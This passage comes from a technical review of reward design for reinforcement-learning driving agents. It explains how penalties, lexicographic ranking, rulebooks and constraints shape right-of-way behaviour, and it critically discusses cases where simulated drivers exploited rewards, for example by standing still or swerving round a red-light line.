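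The strongest opposing evidence comes from larger training runs. Jaeger and colleagues compared Roach's dense reward with a much simpler one, which rewards the driver for the percentage of the route it completes. Minor infractions multiply that reward by a factor below 1, and major ones, such as a collision or running a red light, end the episode. They evaluated both with CARLA's driving score, which combines route completion with penalties for infractions. With 256 steps of experience per policy update, drivers trained on the dense reward scored 34 and those trained on the simple one scored 21. With 1,024 steps per update, the dense-reward score fell to 2 and the simple-reward score rose to 38. With 300 million steps of training, the simple-reward score reached 64.

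With the larger updates, the driver trained on the dense reward learned not to drive on many routes, because it could earn reward for its position and orientation while standing still. A dense reward may therefore help most when training is short, as it was at Zhang's junction, and become a hindrance when the driver has enough experience to learn without it. Jaeger and colleagues did not test right of way separately, so whether a simple reward would teach it at scale is still unknown.

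Ending the episode also makes the penalty for a violation depend on how much of the route is left. The whole route is worth 100 points, and a driver that runs a red light loses the points for the remainder, plus a fixed penalty of 1. Before discounting, that is up to 91 points with 90% of the route to go, but only 6 with 5% to go. A designer who wants the driver to obey the rule equally well throughout the route would need a larger fixed penalty, although Jaeger and colleagues warn that a large one can discourage a driver early in training from driving at all. *TerraZero* can similarly stop or remove an offending car, in addition to deducting points.

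*CORAL* (2026) combines the two approaches for traffic lights, heavily penalising the driver for crossing on red and rewarding it for stopping correctly and for setting off again on green. The reward for setting off is sensible because it gives the driver a reason to end its wait. A separate penalty for idling accumulates if the driver gets stuck. The rule terms are absent from the first stage of training and grow gradually from the second, so the driver learns to move before it learns when to stop.

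### Several rules in one number

A driver has to follow many rules at once, so the reward has to combine them. In *On the Impact of the Rules on Autonomous Drive Learning*, Talamini, Bartoli and colleagues (2020) simulated 40 cars that all used the same policy on a small road network. At each step, a car earned its speed divided by its top speed, minus 1 point for each rule it was breaking. The three rules covered high speed at or near a junction, following too closely, and leaving the right-hand lane without need, but not who goes first.

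With these penalties, a car rarely gains by breaking a rule. A car speeding through a junction earns at most 1 point for its speed and loses 1 for breaking the rule, so it nets zero at best, while a car at the permitted speed, a fifth of the maximum, earns 0.2 points. Cars trained with the rules drove more slowly, at more similar speeds, and had fewer collisions than cars trained without them. In heavy traffic they became so congested that adding cars no longer increased the total distance travelled. The fall in collisions isn't surprising, since two of the three rules make cars slow down or keep their distance. The study shows that drivers respond to a per-step penalty, but a right-of-way rule could have a different effect, because it makes one car wait so that another can go.

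An advantage of subtracting is that each violation lowers the reward by the same amount whatever else is going on, which isn't true of averaging. *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine-Tuning Vision–Language–Action Models with Symbolic Traffic Rules* (Dagda, Asodia and colleagues, 2026) averages over the rules in the Highway Code model described earlier. Its monitor checks safe speed, following distance and priority for pedestrians and cyclists. Each rule that applies to the scene scores +1 if the driver's action satisfies it and −1 if it doesn't. The reward is the average of these scores, plus a bonus of 0.05 times the share of rules satisfied, minus a penalty for departing from what an expert driver did.

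For example, if the car fails to give way to a pedestrian and priority is the only rule that applies, the rule part of the reward is −1. If the car is also driving at a safe speed and keeping its distance, the average is (1 + 1 − 1) / 3, and with the bonus the reward is about +0.37, so an action that endangers the pedestrian earns a positive reward. These numbers again follow from the published formula and don't appear in the article.

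The difference in score between giving way and failing to give way also shrinks as more rules apply. If it stayed large enough, the positive score for the violation wouldn't matter. Satisfying every rule always earns 1.05, so the violation lowers the score by 2.05 points when one rule applies, 1.03 when two apply and 0.68 when three apply. The reduction is smallest in busy scenes, where several rules apply at once, and it is no larger than the reduction for following another car slightly too closely.

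The smaller difference can change which action is best. In an extreme case, the expert used full throttle and giving way requires none, so the model loses 1 point for departing from the expert. If only the priority rule applies, giving way scores 0.05 and copying the expert scores −1, so the model should give way. If all three rules apply, giving way still scores 0.05, but copying the expert scores 0.37 and is the better choice.

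In practice, the reward worked well on the cases that Dagda and colleagues tested. The best of the three learning methods they compared raised the share of rule checks passed from 92.9% to 97.6%, with no observed violations of the priority rule. Averaging had evidently left that rule enough weight in the reward for the model to learn it. However, the test used about 3,600 recorded images, for which the model predicted its next few actions. The model never had to deal with the results of those actions, so the test provides little evidence about whether it would wait long enough for a pedestrian to cross.

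The starting overall pass rate of 92.9% better illustrates how an average can obscure failure on a single rule. Before reinforcement learning, the model had only imitated the expert, and it never slowed down in the test cases where the priority rule applied. The overall rate was still high because the model did well on the other rules, which applied more often.

Other ways of combining scores stop good behaviour elsewhere from offsetting a serious violation. Kamran and colleagues calculate the risk from each vehicle and use only the worst value, so four harmless cars can't compensate for a dangerous one. Jaeger and colleagues multiply their penalty factors, so a factor close to zero removes most of the reward for that step. A designer can also rank the rules, so that no amount of good lane-keeping makes up for a failure to give way. *VehicleArena* (2026), a driving simulator, scores finished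 drives in a similar way. A drive starts with 100 points and loses 15 for a near miss at a junction, 10 for blocking a junction and 5 for stopping without reason, but a red-light violation or an at-fault collision sets the whole score to zero.

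## Ranking the rule against safety and speed

When a reward adds speed, safety and right of way into one number, a driver will commit any violation that saves enough time to outweigh its penalty. A larger penalty only increases the time a violation must save.

In principle, a single number can preserve a ranking. *Receding Horizon Planning with Rule Hierarchies for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) does this by making each rule's weight grow exponentially with its priority. With weights of 1, 2.01 and about 4.04, satisfying the top rule is always worth more than satisfying both of the others. The paper applies this to a planner, a program that compares possible paths before driving one, and it works because each rule can contribute its weight only once. A learning driver, however, collects reward for speed at every step, so speed is worth more the longer the wait it avoids.

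Alternatively, the driver can learn a separate set of value estimates for each objective and choose an action by ruling out options one objective at a time, starting with the most important.

### Choosing by elimination

This method is called thresholded lexicographic Q-learning. "Lexicographic" refers to dictionary order, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same. Zoltán Gábor and colleagues proposed the method in 1998, and Li and Czarnecki adapted it to neural networks and driving in *Urban Driving with Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018).

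Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the estimated value of action a in situation s for objective i, and let A₀ contain every action. For each objective in turn, the program keeps

Aᵢ = { a in Aᵢ₋₁ : Qᵢ(s, a) ≥ best Qᵢ in Aᵢ₋₁ − δᵢ }

An action counts as acceptable if it is worse than the best remaining action by no more than the tolerance δᵢ. The best action always passes, so the list never becomes empty. A safety checker that forces braking also takes actions away from the driver, but here the program removes actions based on its own learned estimates.

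Suppose the driver is 15 metres short of the line and a car with priority is coming from the right. That car would probably brake in time if the driver went first. All the values in this table are invented:

| Action | Safety | Right of way | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive on | −0.10 | −0.90 | 1.0 |
| Roll slowly up to the line | −0.05 | −0.15 | 0.4 |
| Stop at once | 0.00 | −0.05 | 0.0 |

With a tolerance of 0.2 for both safety and right of way, all three actions pass the safety test, because each is within 0.2 of the best safety value. The best right-of-way value is −0.05, so an action needs at least −0.25 to pass, which rules out driving on. Of the two remaining actions, the driver picks the one with the better speed value, which is rolling up to the line.

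Rolling also has the higher row total, with 0.2 points against 0 for driving on. But if the designer doubles the weight of speed, driving on scores 1.0 and rolling 0.6. Under the ranking, the program has already removed driving on, so no value for speed can restore it.

The tolerances matter just as much. With a safety tolerance of zero, stopping at once would be the only option left, and the car would halt 15 metres from the line for a safety gain of 0.05. With a right-of-way tolerance of 0.9, driving on would be allowed, and the car would choose it because it is the fastest option.

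Gábor's version uses a fixed threshold instead of a distance from the best action. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls these absolute thresholding and absolute slacking, respectively. Li and Czarnecki switched to slack because a neural network's estimates are too inaccurate for fixed thresholds. They show that the errors must stay below (1 − 1/γ)τ, where τ is the threshold, to avoid adding bias. For a discount factor γ of 0.99 and a threshold of −0.2, this limit is about 0.002.

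A weakness of slack is that the driver can use the tolerance again at every step. Li and Czarnecki prove that the total loss on an objective, compared with the best policy that the higher objectives allow, stays below δ/(1 − γ). With a tolerance δ of 0.2 and a discount factor γ of 0.99, that limit is 20 points, while a collision loses 1 point in their reward. The proof therefore gives very little protection, so tests have to show whether the driver is safe.

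### A ranked driver at a junction

Li and Czarnecki trained their driver in the traffic simulator SUMO, at a crossing of a major and a minor road with random traffic. Cars on the minor road had to yield. The driver could choose among seven levels of braking and acceleration and two lane changes, and it observed up to 32 other vehicles. Its objectives, in order of importance, were:

1. **Valid lane changes.** A hand-written rule removes changes into lanes that don't exist and changes inside the junction.
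2. **Safety.** The driver loses 1 point for a collision, or when it is less than three seconds from one and the time is still falling.
3. **Regulation.** It loses 1 point for failing to yield, 0.02 for failing to proceed when it has right of way, and up to 1 for being in the wrong lane for its turn.
4. **Comfort and speed.** Another hand-written rule prefers acceleration up to the speed limit and avoids extreme actions.

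Li and Czarnecki gave the priority flag only to the regulation objective because they wanted the safety objective to learn collision avoidance in general. The safety objective's estimates therefore cannot depend on another car slowing down because the law requires it to. The regulation objective's inputs include the flags and the driver's own speed and position, but not the distances to other cars. Whether a gap is judged large enough therefore depends mostly on the safety objective and on whatever rule the simulator uses to set the flag.

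Before discounting, the right-of-way penalty for one failure to yield equals the penalty for fifty steps of failing to proceed. Waiting one more step makes a difference of only about 0.02, well within the tolerance of 0.2 that Li and Czarnecki used in training, so the regulation objective would rarely rule it out. By this arithmetic, the car starts moving mainly because of the preference for acceleration at the bottom of the ranking.

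Separate objectives also help with exploration. A learner that tries actions at random may crash before it reaches the junction and so learn nothing about yielding. Li and Czarnecki's program can instead explore one objective at a time, choosing at random only from the actions that the more important objectives allow.

They compared a single-sum driver with two ranked ones, and tested each in 1,000 random episodes:

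| Driver | Collisions | Yielding violations | Turning violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single weighted sum | 32.9% | 8.5% | 16.4% |
| Ranked | 10.9% | 0.9% | 7.6% |
| Ranked, with new safety network | 3.6% | 1.0% | 2.4% |

The first two drivers trained for 30 hours. Li and Czarnecki stopped training the third after 18 hours because it was no longer improving. Its safety network estimates the danger from each surrounding vehicle separately, then uses the worst estimate for each action. This driver reached a good policy within 500,000 training steps, while the other ranked driver needed 3 million, but each of its steps took nearly twice as long to compute.

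The new network explains part of the gap between the best driver and the single-sum driver. It reduced collisions from 10.9% to 3.6%, but apparently did not contribute to the improvement in yielding. Yielding violations had already fallen to 0.9% without it, and the difference between 0.9% and 1.0% is a single episode in this test.

Even the comparison between the first two rows doesn't isolate the effect of ranking. The ranked driver had less to learn because it had a second network for regulation, and hand-written rules handled lane changes and comfort. Li and Czarnecki also adjusted its safety tolerance by hand before the test. They tried other weights for the single-sum driver and found nothing significantly better, but they note that a good set may exist. Finding one takes a lot of training because the driver has to train again for every new set of weights.

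The single-sum driver's collision rate fell for a while during training, but videos showed that it had learned to stop abruptly in the middle of the road and wait until all the traffic had cleared. Li and Czarnecki count time-outs as yielding violations in their learning curves, which at least prevents a driver that never moves from getting a perfect score.

They then tested the best driver on a ring road it had never seen, where entering cars must yield to those already on the ring. Without further training, it collided in 3.5% of episodes and violated the yielding rule in 0.4%. However, the flag still marked who had priority, so the test provides little evidence of how well a driver would cope with a changed rule on its own.

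These were good results for 2018, but a driver that crashes in one of every 28 episodes is far from usable.

### Newer evidence, and the size of the tolerance

Deshpande, Vaufreydaz and Spalanzani (2021), in *Navigation in Urban Environments Amongst Pedestrians Using Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning*, ranked just two objectives, safety above speed, for a car among up to 30 pedestrians. Their ranked drivers had no collisions in 100 test episodes on the training map, while single-sum drivers avoided collisions in 97 or 98. A difference of two or three episodes is weak evidence. The ranked drivers also stopped less often, even though they put safety first. They stopped about 6 times per episode, compared with 7 to 11.5 times for the single-sum drivers. Deshpande and colleagues think the single-sum drivers braked more because they were constantly balancing near misses against speed.

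*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger comparison at unsignalized junctions. Its driver uses a camera and a laser scanner in CARLA and ranks safety first, followed by risk, lane keeping, progress and comfort. Right of way isn't among the objectives, so the results concern ranking in general.

The network estimates a range of possible outcomes for each action, from unlucky to lucky, instead of one average. The program compares each action with the best available outcome at every point in that range. If two actions differ by less than the tolerance, it treats them as equal and chooses between them using the next objective. During training, the estimates for lower objectives include only future actions that the higher objectives would leave available.

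In the densest traffic, the best version of this driver that follows the full order completed 63.7% of its test drives, compared with 43.4% for a driver trained on a weighted sum of the same rewards. Collisions fell from 53.8% to 35.3%. Nearly all of this gain depended on the tolerance:

| Driver in the densest traffic | Success |
|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 43.4% |
| Weighted sum, several output heads | 49.8% |
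| Separate estimates per objective, averaged | 39.1% |
| Ranked, tolerance 0.4 | 45.5% |
| Ranked, tolerance 0.2 | 63.7% |

With the looser tolerance, the ranked driver was hardly better than the ordinary weighted sum and worse than a weighted-sum driver with a larger network. Li and Czarnecki's experiment leaves open whether the benefit comes from learning separate estimates or from ranking them. In the third row, learning separate estimates did not help when the program averaged them at the end, so the benefit seems to come from the order itself. However, the results varied a lot between training runs. Each driver had only three runs, and the weighted sum's success rate had a standard deviation of almost 18 percentage points.

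A tolerance can be too tight. Abouelazm and colleagues warn that under a strict order, the driver may give up a large amount of progress for a negligible gain in clearance, and end up standing still. Value estimates are noisy, so two equally safe actions almost never have exactly equal estimates. With no tolerance, noise in the safety estimates would determine the action, and right of way and speed would have no effect.

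A model can also learn a priority rule without ranking. The model in *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine Tuning Vision Language Action Models* learned to give way to pedestrians from an averaged reward, and violations rose from zero to 6.1% when the researchers removed that rule and retrained the model.

### Rulebooks and lawful exceptions

A longer list of rules needs a more flexible structure than a single ranking from first to last. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) presents one, the rulebook, developed for nuTonomy's self-driving cars. Each rule in a rulebook is a function that measures how badly a drive violates it, with zero for full compliance. The designer ranks some rules above others and may leave some pairs unranked.

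Drive x is at least as good as drive y if, for every rule that x violates more than y does, there is a higher-ranked rule that x violates less. Suppose an obstacle blocks the lane and the car cannot stop in time. Swerving crosses a double solid line, while staying in the lane causes a collision. The rule against collisions outranks the rule about the line, so the car should swerve. If two rules are unranked relative to each other and each drive is better on one of them, the rulebook ranks neither drive above the other, and the developers are free to choose. A rulebook that ranks all its rules in a single sequence gives the same lexicographic order as before.

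The rules have to measure how severely they are broken, because a car may need to break one of them for a good reason. A speed rule that returns only "broken" or "not broken" gives the car no reason to slow down once it has exceeded the limit. If the rule measures the time spent above the limit, the car keeps the violation short. Similarly, if a car has to enter in front of another that has right of way, it should still prefer the entry that makes the other car brake least.

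*Rule-based Evaluation and Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021) uses a simpler structure that groups equally important rules and ranks the groups in a strict order. It first compares two drives by the most important rule each one breaks. If these rules belong to the same group, the drive with the smaller violation is better.

Bogdoll, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Informed Reinforcement Learning for Situation-Aware Traffic Rule Exceptions*, added a rulebook to the reward of a reinforcement-learning driver. German law generally forbids crossing a solid line but allows it when something blocks the lane. The team built 1,000 such scenarios in CARLA, each 80 metres long with an obstacle on the route, and used 800 of them for training.

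The driver follows three rules: avoid collisions, stay in the lane and stay on the road. In normal driving, all three have a coefficient of 1. When the car approaches an obstacle, the lane and road coefficients drop to 0.1, while the collision coefficient stays at 1. Driving 20 metres outside the lane would then lose the driver 2 points instead of 20, leaving aside a scaling factor for the lane rule. Passing the obstacle and finishing in the right lane earns 60 points, but finishing in the wrong lane earns only 10.

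Training lasted 40,000 steps, the first 3,000 of them in ordinary traffic without obstacles. The team tested two learning algorithms. Some drivers steered directly, while others chose a short path for a separate controller to follow. The rulebook had no clear effect on drivers that steered directly. Drivers that chose paths did much better, and adding the rulebook improved their results further. The best driver completed most scenarios, and when it failed, it had usually returned to its lane too early.

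The rulebook's modest contribution is consistent with the reward values. If the scaling factor is close to 1, a driver that loses the full 20 points for leaving its lane still gains 40 by passing the obstacle. It would learn the manoeuvre without an exception, though perhaps more slowly.

Although the study uses the terminology of rulebooks, its reward is still a single sum. The exception temporarily reduces the penalty for one violation, and enough reward could still outweigh the penalty for a collision. The simulator also signals exactly when the exception applies. On a real road, the car would have to recognise that the vehicle ahead is an obstacle and not just the end of a queue.

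An exception to the right-of-way rule would raise the same problem. It could let the driver waiting for the broken-down car at the German junction go, but only if the system could distinguish a broken-down car from one that is about to set off.

### Setting a limit instead of a price

In constrained reinforcement learning, the designer sets a limit on violations, such as a 1% infraction rate for right of way, and training searches for the best driver within that limit. This method uses neither fixed weights nor a ranking.

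The usual method gives the violation a penalty weight λ, called a Lagrange multiplier, and maximises

J_R − λ (J_C − d)

Here J_R is the expected reward, J_C is the expected amount of violation and d is the limit on J_C. The program raises λ while J_C exceeds d. When J_C is within the limit, the program lowers λ, which lets the driver give more weight to speed. The designer no longer has to guess the right penalty. *CRLLK* (Easwaran, 2025) used this approach for lane keeping instead of the long searches usually needed to set such weights.

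*Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) adapts the idea to the method that many developers now use to fine-tune large models, including driving models. It generates a group of attempts at the same task and scores each one relative to the rest, dividing by the spread of scores in the group. Girgis and colleagues found that adding up rewards and penalties before this division distorts the weights. A penalty's influence then depends on how much it varies within the group as well as on λ.

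This matters when violations are rare. If 1% of attempts break a rule, the standard deviation of a yes-or-no penalty is about 0.1, compared with 0.5 if half of them do. Other things being equal, the same λ would therefore have about a fifth of the influence when the driver is close to obeying the rule. Girgis and colleagues divide each term by its own spread before adding the terms. On a driving benchmark and two other tasks, their method stayed closer to the specified limits and performed as well or better.

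At unsignalized junctions, learning the penalty weight has so far made only a small difference. In *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, Leng, Yu and colleagues (2025) limited the predicted risk of collision, not right-of-way violations, for cars turning left, turning right and going straight on. A standard driver with a learned penalty weight collided in 12.6% of test episodes on average, compared with 13.7% for one with a fixed safety penalty.

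Their own method had a collision rate of 1.6%, and 0.5% of episodes ended in a time-out. It also corrects risky actions before the car carries them out, and its network can focus on the most important vehicles. That network alone reduced collisions from 15.2% to 4.3%, while the safety components alone reduced them to 7.6%. As in Li and Czarnecki's study, much of the improvement came from a better way of processing the surrounding traffic.

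A limit also permits violations that a ranking would not. A driver with an allowance of 1% gains most by using it where breaking the rule saves the most time. *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* (2026) points out that standard multiplier methods enforce the limit only on average over a whole drive. If one junction in ten is difficult, a car could yield at all the easy ones, fail to yield at a tenth of the difficult ones, and still average 1%. One remedy is to learn a separate multiplier for each situation, so that the penalty rises where violations happen.

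### Who decides the order

Huang and colleagues rank their three motorway rules by their consequences. Safe distance comes first because it prevents collisions, the no-overtaking sign second because it keeps traffic orderly, and the rule against driving faster than traffic on the left last because it mainly concerns efficiency. Few people would object to that order, but agreeing on one for a whole traffic code is harder. Censi and colleagues had about 15 rules in their production software and estimated that fully covering Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, in roughly a dozen ranked groups.

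The right ranking can also change with the situation. *ScenicRules* (2026), a set of test scenarios for ranked driving rules, gives the example of an ambulance on duty, for which progress may outrank keeping to the correct side of the road. Always ranking caution above clarity would be wrong in dense traffic at a junction, where hesitation confuses other drivers and *ScenicRules* gives more weight to rules that make a car's intentions clear.

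An experiment by Censi and colleagues shows how much can depend on the order of the rules. While a test car was driving at 9.5 metres per second, they fed its planner false detections of two vehicles suddenly appearing about 12 metres ahead, one in the car's own lane and one in the opposite lane. The car could not stop in time. When the rulebook treated all collisions alike, the planner chose to swerve into the opposite lane, where the car had more room to brake and would hit the other vehicle more slowly. When avoiding collisions for which the car was at fault ranked above avoiding those caused by others, the planner kept the car in its lane, even though the impact would be faster.

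The second order protects the manufacturer from blame but results in a harder crash. Censi and colleagues argue that engineers shouldn't make such choices, and that national or global regulations should set priorities concerning safety and liability after public debate. Li and Czarnecki had no such regulation to follow when they ranked right of way below safety and above comfort. They chose this order because they believed human drivers think similarly.

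## Showing the driver who has priority

A penalty for failing to yield can teach a driver to yield only if the driver can tell which vehicles it has to wait for. Designers can show the neural network the signs, and it then has to learn from experience how they determine who goes first. Alternatively, an ordinary program can work out priority and give the network a flag for each vehicle showing whether to yield to it, so the network only has to learn how to act on the flags.

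### From stop lines to flags

Some recent driving policies work directly from images, so the network would have to recognise signs and road markings before it could apply them. It can skip that step for markings supplied as lines on a map. Sisask and colleagues give each of their Tartu drivers the 200 nearest pieces of road within 100 metres, as short straight segments with a position and a direction. These segments represent lane centres, road edges and the lines where cars may have to stop. The drivers also observe the position, speed and size of the 63 nearest objects. Gigaflow, which Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) present in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, also includes stop lines in its drivers' observations. Jaeger and colleagues use an image of the scene from above, in which each point is labelled by the kind of thing there.

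Inputs drawn from a map require little beyond the map and the car's position on it, but they leave the network with a lot to learn. If the northbound car at the crossroads now has a yield sign, the network has to learn that the line across the car's lane applies to it, that the cars from the east and west have no such line, and that only cars whose paths cross its own matter. If the map omits the line, the junction looks like one without signs. A driver that had learned the German rules would then still wait for the car on its right, but would pull out in front of the one on its left.

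For simplicity, Xu and colleagues assume that the car correctly senses whether it is on a priority road. That fact is enough in their example, where every junction joins a priority road and an ordinary one, but it can't represent priority to the right.

The priority flag used by Zhang and colleagues leaves the network much less to learn. Their rule monitor sets the flag from the map's lane priorities and each vehicle's lane. The network still has to learn how large a gap it needs. It depends completely on the flag for priority, because the rest of the observation gives only another vehicle's speed and its distance to the conflict area, which don't show whether it is coming from the right or the left. If the map is out of date or the monitor places a car in the wrong lane, no other input could reveal the mistake, and the policy may pull out in front of a car with priority or wait for a car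 that is waiting for it.

The article uses the same symbol for this flag and for the monitor's test of whether a vehicle is close enough to count, but doesn't say whether they are the same. If they are, the flag also shows the driver which vehicles currently count towards a violation. The article describes the baseline driver, which has no rule term, only by its rewards, so it is also unclear whether that driver had the flag. If it did, its high infraction rate suggests that a flag achieves little when the reward doesn't reflect it. If it didn't, it may have done worse than the other two drivers partly because it lacked the flag.

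### Relations in a graph

Designers can also represent a junction as a graph, in which nodes stand for vehicles and lanes and edges stand for relations between them. *Geometric Deep Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2023) presents software that builds such graphs and adds a dedicated type of edge between lanes that cross. This edge is symmetric, so it shows the network that two paths conflict but not which vehicle goes first.

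*Model-based graph reinforcement learning for inductive traffic signal control* (2022) controls traffic lights, not cars, but its graph includes the missing priority information. Each connection through a junction has a feature for whether vehicles following it have priority over those on alternative connections. A driver's graph could use the same feature, or a one-way edge from the lane that must yield to the lane it yields to. A program would have to derive this from the map and signs, as it does for the per-vehicle flag, and the network would still have to learn which vehicles on those lanes matter at a given moment. An error in the graph would affect every vehicle on the lane, whereas a wrong flag affects only one.

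The best evidence for graphs concerns driving in general. Meyer, Peiss and Althoff (2023), in *Deep Occupancy-Predictive Representations for Autonomous Driving*, trained drivers to control their acceleration along fixed routes through simulated traffic in the Munich area. Drivers reached their goal in 39.9% of tests when the graph contained only vehicles and in 49.0% when it also contained lanes. The success rate was highest, at 72.9%, when the graph network was first trained to predict which parts of the route other vehicles would occupy over the next 2.4 seconds.

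The study has no right-of-way term in its reward and doesn't report infractions. A prediction of how other cars will move can still reflect priority without an explicit label. If the simulated cars obey the signs, the network will learn that a car on the main road keeps coming while one at a yield line slows down. The driver can then forecast who will go first, which is useful for avoiding a crash but may differ from who is entitled to go.

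A general description of the road can also lack details needed for a particular rule. When Huang and colleagues built a graph of vehicles to predict compliance with their motorway rules, they had to add features chosen for those rules to the standard ones, such as the distance to the next no-overtaking sign.

### Cars drawn in black and white

In *End-to-End Intersection Handling using Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Capasso and colleagues encode priority in images. Each car observes a 50 by 50 metre square around itself as four greyscale images, which show the drivable road, its planned path, the cars, and its own sign. In the image of the cars, those with priority over the driver are black, and all others, including the driver's own car, are white. A stop sign appears as a black line and a yield sign as a white one, while no line means the car is on the main road.

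The simulator sets the colours from the signs, and uses priority to the right when two cars have the same sign or none. The driver receives both its own sign and the priorities worked out from the signs. It also receives its current speed, its target speed and the last four versions of each image, from which it can judge how the other cars are moving.

All the cars in training were learners that shared one policy. They practised at three junctions with three, four and eight entry lanes, and at most one car started from each lane. The simulator kept reassigning routes and signs at random, so an arm with a stop sign in one episode could be the main road in the next, and a driver could not simply memorise which arm goes first. Capasso and colleagues left out cases where every arm has the same sign, because each car might then have to wait for the one on its right. This also excludes the German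 junction without signs.

The reward for the driver's acceleration gives 1 point for reaching the goal and a small amount for speed. It deducts 1 point for a time-out or a crash with a black car, but only 0.5 for a crash with a white car. There is no penalty for crossing ahead of a black car if the two don't collide.

The smaller penalty makes a driver bolder towards cars that should give way to it. Compared with reaching the goal, a crash with a black car is 2 points worse and a crash with a white car 1.5 points worse. Leaving aside discounting and the reward for speed, a driver should therefore accept a third more risk of a crash when the other car is white. (This calculation uses the published reward values but doesn't appear in the article.)

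The trained drivers nearly always reached their goals:

| Driver's sign | Easy junction | Medium junction | Hard junction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.8% | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| Yield | 99.5% | 99.1% | 99.1% |
| Stop | 99.2% | 99.2% | 97.2% |

Each figure is an average over several tests of 3,000 episodes, with different amounts of traffic. Results were worst with a stop sign at the hard junction, where 1.6% of episodes timed out and 1.2% ended in a crash. Cars with a stop sign there averaged 5.9 metres per second, compared with 8.2 for cars without a sign.

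These success rates don't show that the drivers obeyed the rule, because drivers that ignored every sign but avoided each other skilfully could have about the same success rates. The cars set off after random delays, so some will have crossed when no other car was near. When two cars met, one that pushed in ahead of a car with priority still succeeded as long as the other braked. The other car had good reason to brake, since it would also lose points in a crash.

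Capasso and colleagues recognised this, so they ran the separate test with simultaneous arrivals. They ran 9,000 episodes at each junction. At least one car crossed before another with higher priority in 1.5% of episodes at the easy junction, 1.0% at the medium one and 13.7% at the hard one.

The jump at the hard junction is probably less serious than it looks, because one infraction among up to eight cars counts against the whole episode. With a car in every lane, the junctions have 3, 6 and 28 possible pairs of cars. If infractions occurred independently, the three rates would correspond to roughly 0.5%, 0.2% and 0.5% per pair. Many of those pairs never cross paths, so these figures are rough. The team attributes the increase to the extra room at the hard junction, but the number of encounters could explain much of it.

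The test is good evidence that the drivers used what they were shown about priority. The signs were random and the speeds equal, so a driver without this information would often have got the order wrong. The drivers most likely got it from the colours, because each sees only its own sign and can't tell from a yield sign alone whether the car opposite has a stop sign or no sign. But the team never hid or changed the colours to see whether the order changed, and did not test what happens when the colours are wrong. A driver that had only seen correct colours would have had no reason to learn to check them against anything else.

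Two further tests measure how well the drivers handle gaps in traffic, but not whether they can tell who has priority. In heavy traffic at the hard junction, a driver starting from a stop sign timed out much less often than a hand-written rule that waited until every approaching car was a fixed time away. The team also placed its driver among recorded vehicles at four real junctions, and it succeeded in more than 99% of 2,702 episodes. Recorded vehicles can't react to a new car, so the driver always had the lowest priority and never had to decide which vehicles to wait for.

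### The unused stop lines of Tartu

The Tartu drivers could see the stop lines, but the reward had no term for them. To find out whether the drivers used the lines anyway, Sisask and colleagues tested the less experienced of their two models, which had trained on 57 years of driving.

In 63 constructed encounters at junctions and roundabouts, a car on the main road met a car on a side road with a stop line. The two would have collided if both had kept their speed. There were no collisions, but the main-road car yielded in 59% of the encounters and the side-road car in only 41%.

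These shares correspond to about 37 and 26 encounters. Tossing a coin 63 times would produce a split at least this uneven about one time in five, so the drivers had not clearly learned the reverse of the legal rule. They seem to have settled who went first in some other way, presumably based on small differences in position and speed.

The researchers then hid the stop lines and repeated all 63 encounters. The outcome changed in only one, where the side-road car had gone first with the line visible but yielded with it hidden. The drivers might still have recognised a side road by its shape, but if so, they did not use this to give way either.

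The missed stop signs on the CARLA routes fit this result, since the car stopped for other vehicles but not for the stop line. This was usually enough to avoid collisions, although two of its 15 collisions with other vehicles happened because it failed to yield at a four-way stop.

The results were similar at crosswalks, which the map also marks with lines. When a pedestrian stood waiting, the car stopped in 39% of 64 tests. When the pedestrian was already walking across, it stopped in front of the crosswalk in 14% of tests, passed behind the pedestrian in 71%, and passed in front in 15%. Sisask and colleagues count passing behind as yielding, for a total of 85%, but a driver that only avoided collisions would also pass behind the pedestrian.

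Traffic lights were also lines on the map, but crossing one on red carried a penalty. The researchers inspected 110 red-light violations. In about 84% of them, the car had already crossed the line when the light changed, which CARLA counts as a violation but the training reward did not. In the other 16%, the car avoided the penalty by swerving into the oncoming lane and driving round the end of the red line, which covered only the lane entering the junction.

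This is dangerous driving, but it suggests the policy was responding to the red line. The lights in training changed at random, so a red light probably gave little information about whether other cars were coming, and the penalty was the main reason to respond to it. Sisask and colleagues suggest closing the loophole with an additional penalty for driving through the junction on red.

The drivers also got stuck in 17% of the CARLA scenarios. In some cases, a driver tried to pass the vehicle in front despite an oncoming car. Both braked in time, but then neither moved. CARLA controlled the oncoming car, whereas in training a copy of the policy would have, and the researchers conclude that their drivers rely too heavily on others to cooperate. In other cases, the car stopped halfway through a tight turn even though it had room to finish, perhaps because it had rarely met such turns in Tartu.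 Stop lines wouldn't have helped in either case, since they don't show who goes first when two cars meet in a narrow gap, or how to steer through a bend.

### When an input is worth using

A driver can learn to obey a sign that has no reward of its own, although the Tartu result might suggest otherwise. In an older experiment, reported in *Emergent Road Rules In Multi-Agent Driving Environments*, Pal, Philion and colleagues (2020) trained cars by self-play at a four-way junction with a traffic signal. The cars learned to obey the signal even though the reward covered only reaching the destination quickly and smoothly and avoiding collisions.

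The cars obeyed the signal more when there were more of them and when their sensors were worse. The sensors were degraded by randomly deleting some readings from each car's simulated laser scanner. A signal that makes the crossing traffic predictable helps a car with poor sensors more, because a car that can see everyone clearly can sometimes cross safely on red. The collision penalty was therefore enough to make the signal worth using.

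The cars received the signal as one of three numbers, but that penalty did not determine which number meant red. Pal and colleagues had to watch the trained drivers to find out. Any assignment would have worked equally well as long as all the cars shared it. At another junction, their cars left in order of arrival about 85% of the time, though they were not rewarded for it. Leaving in that order happens to resemble the Californian rule, but it would be wrong at a junction with a main road.

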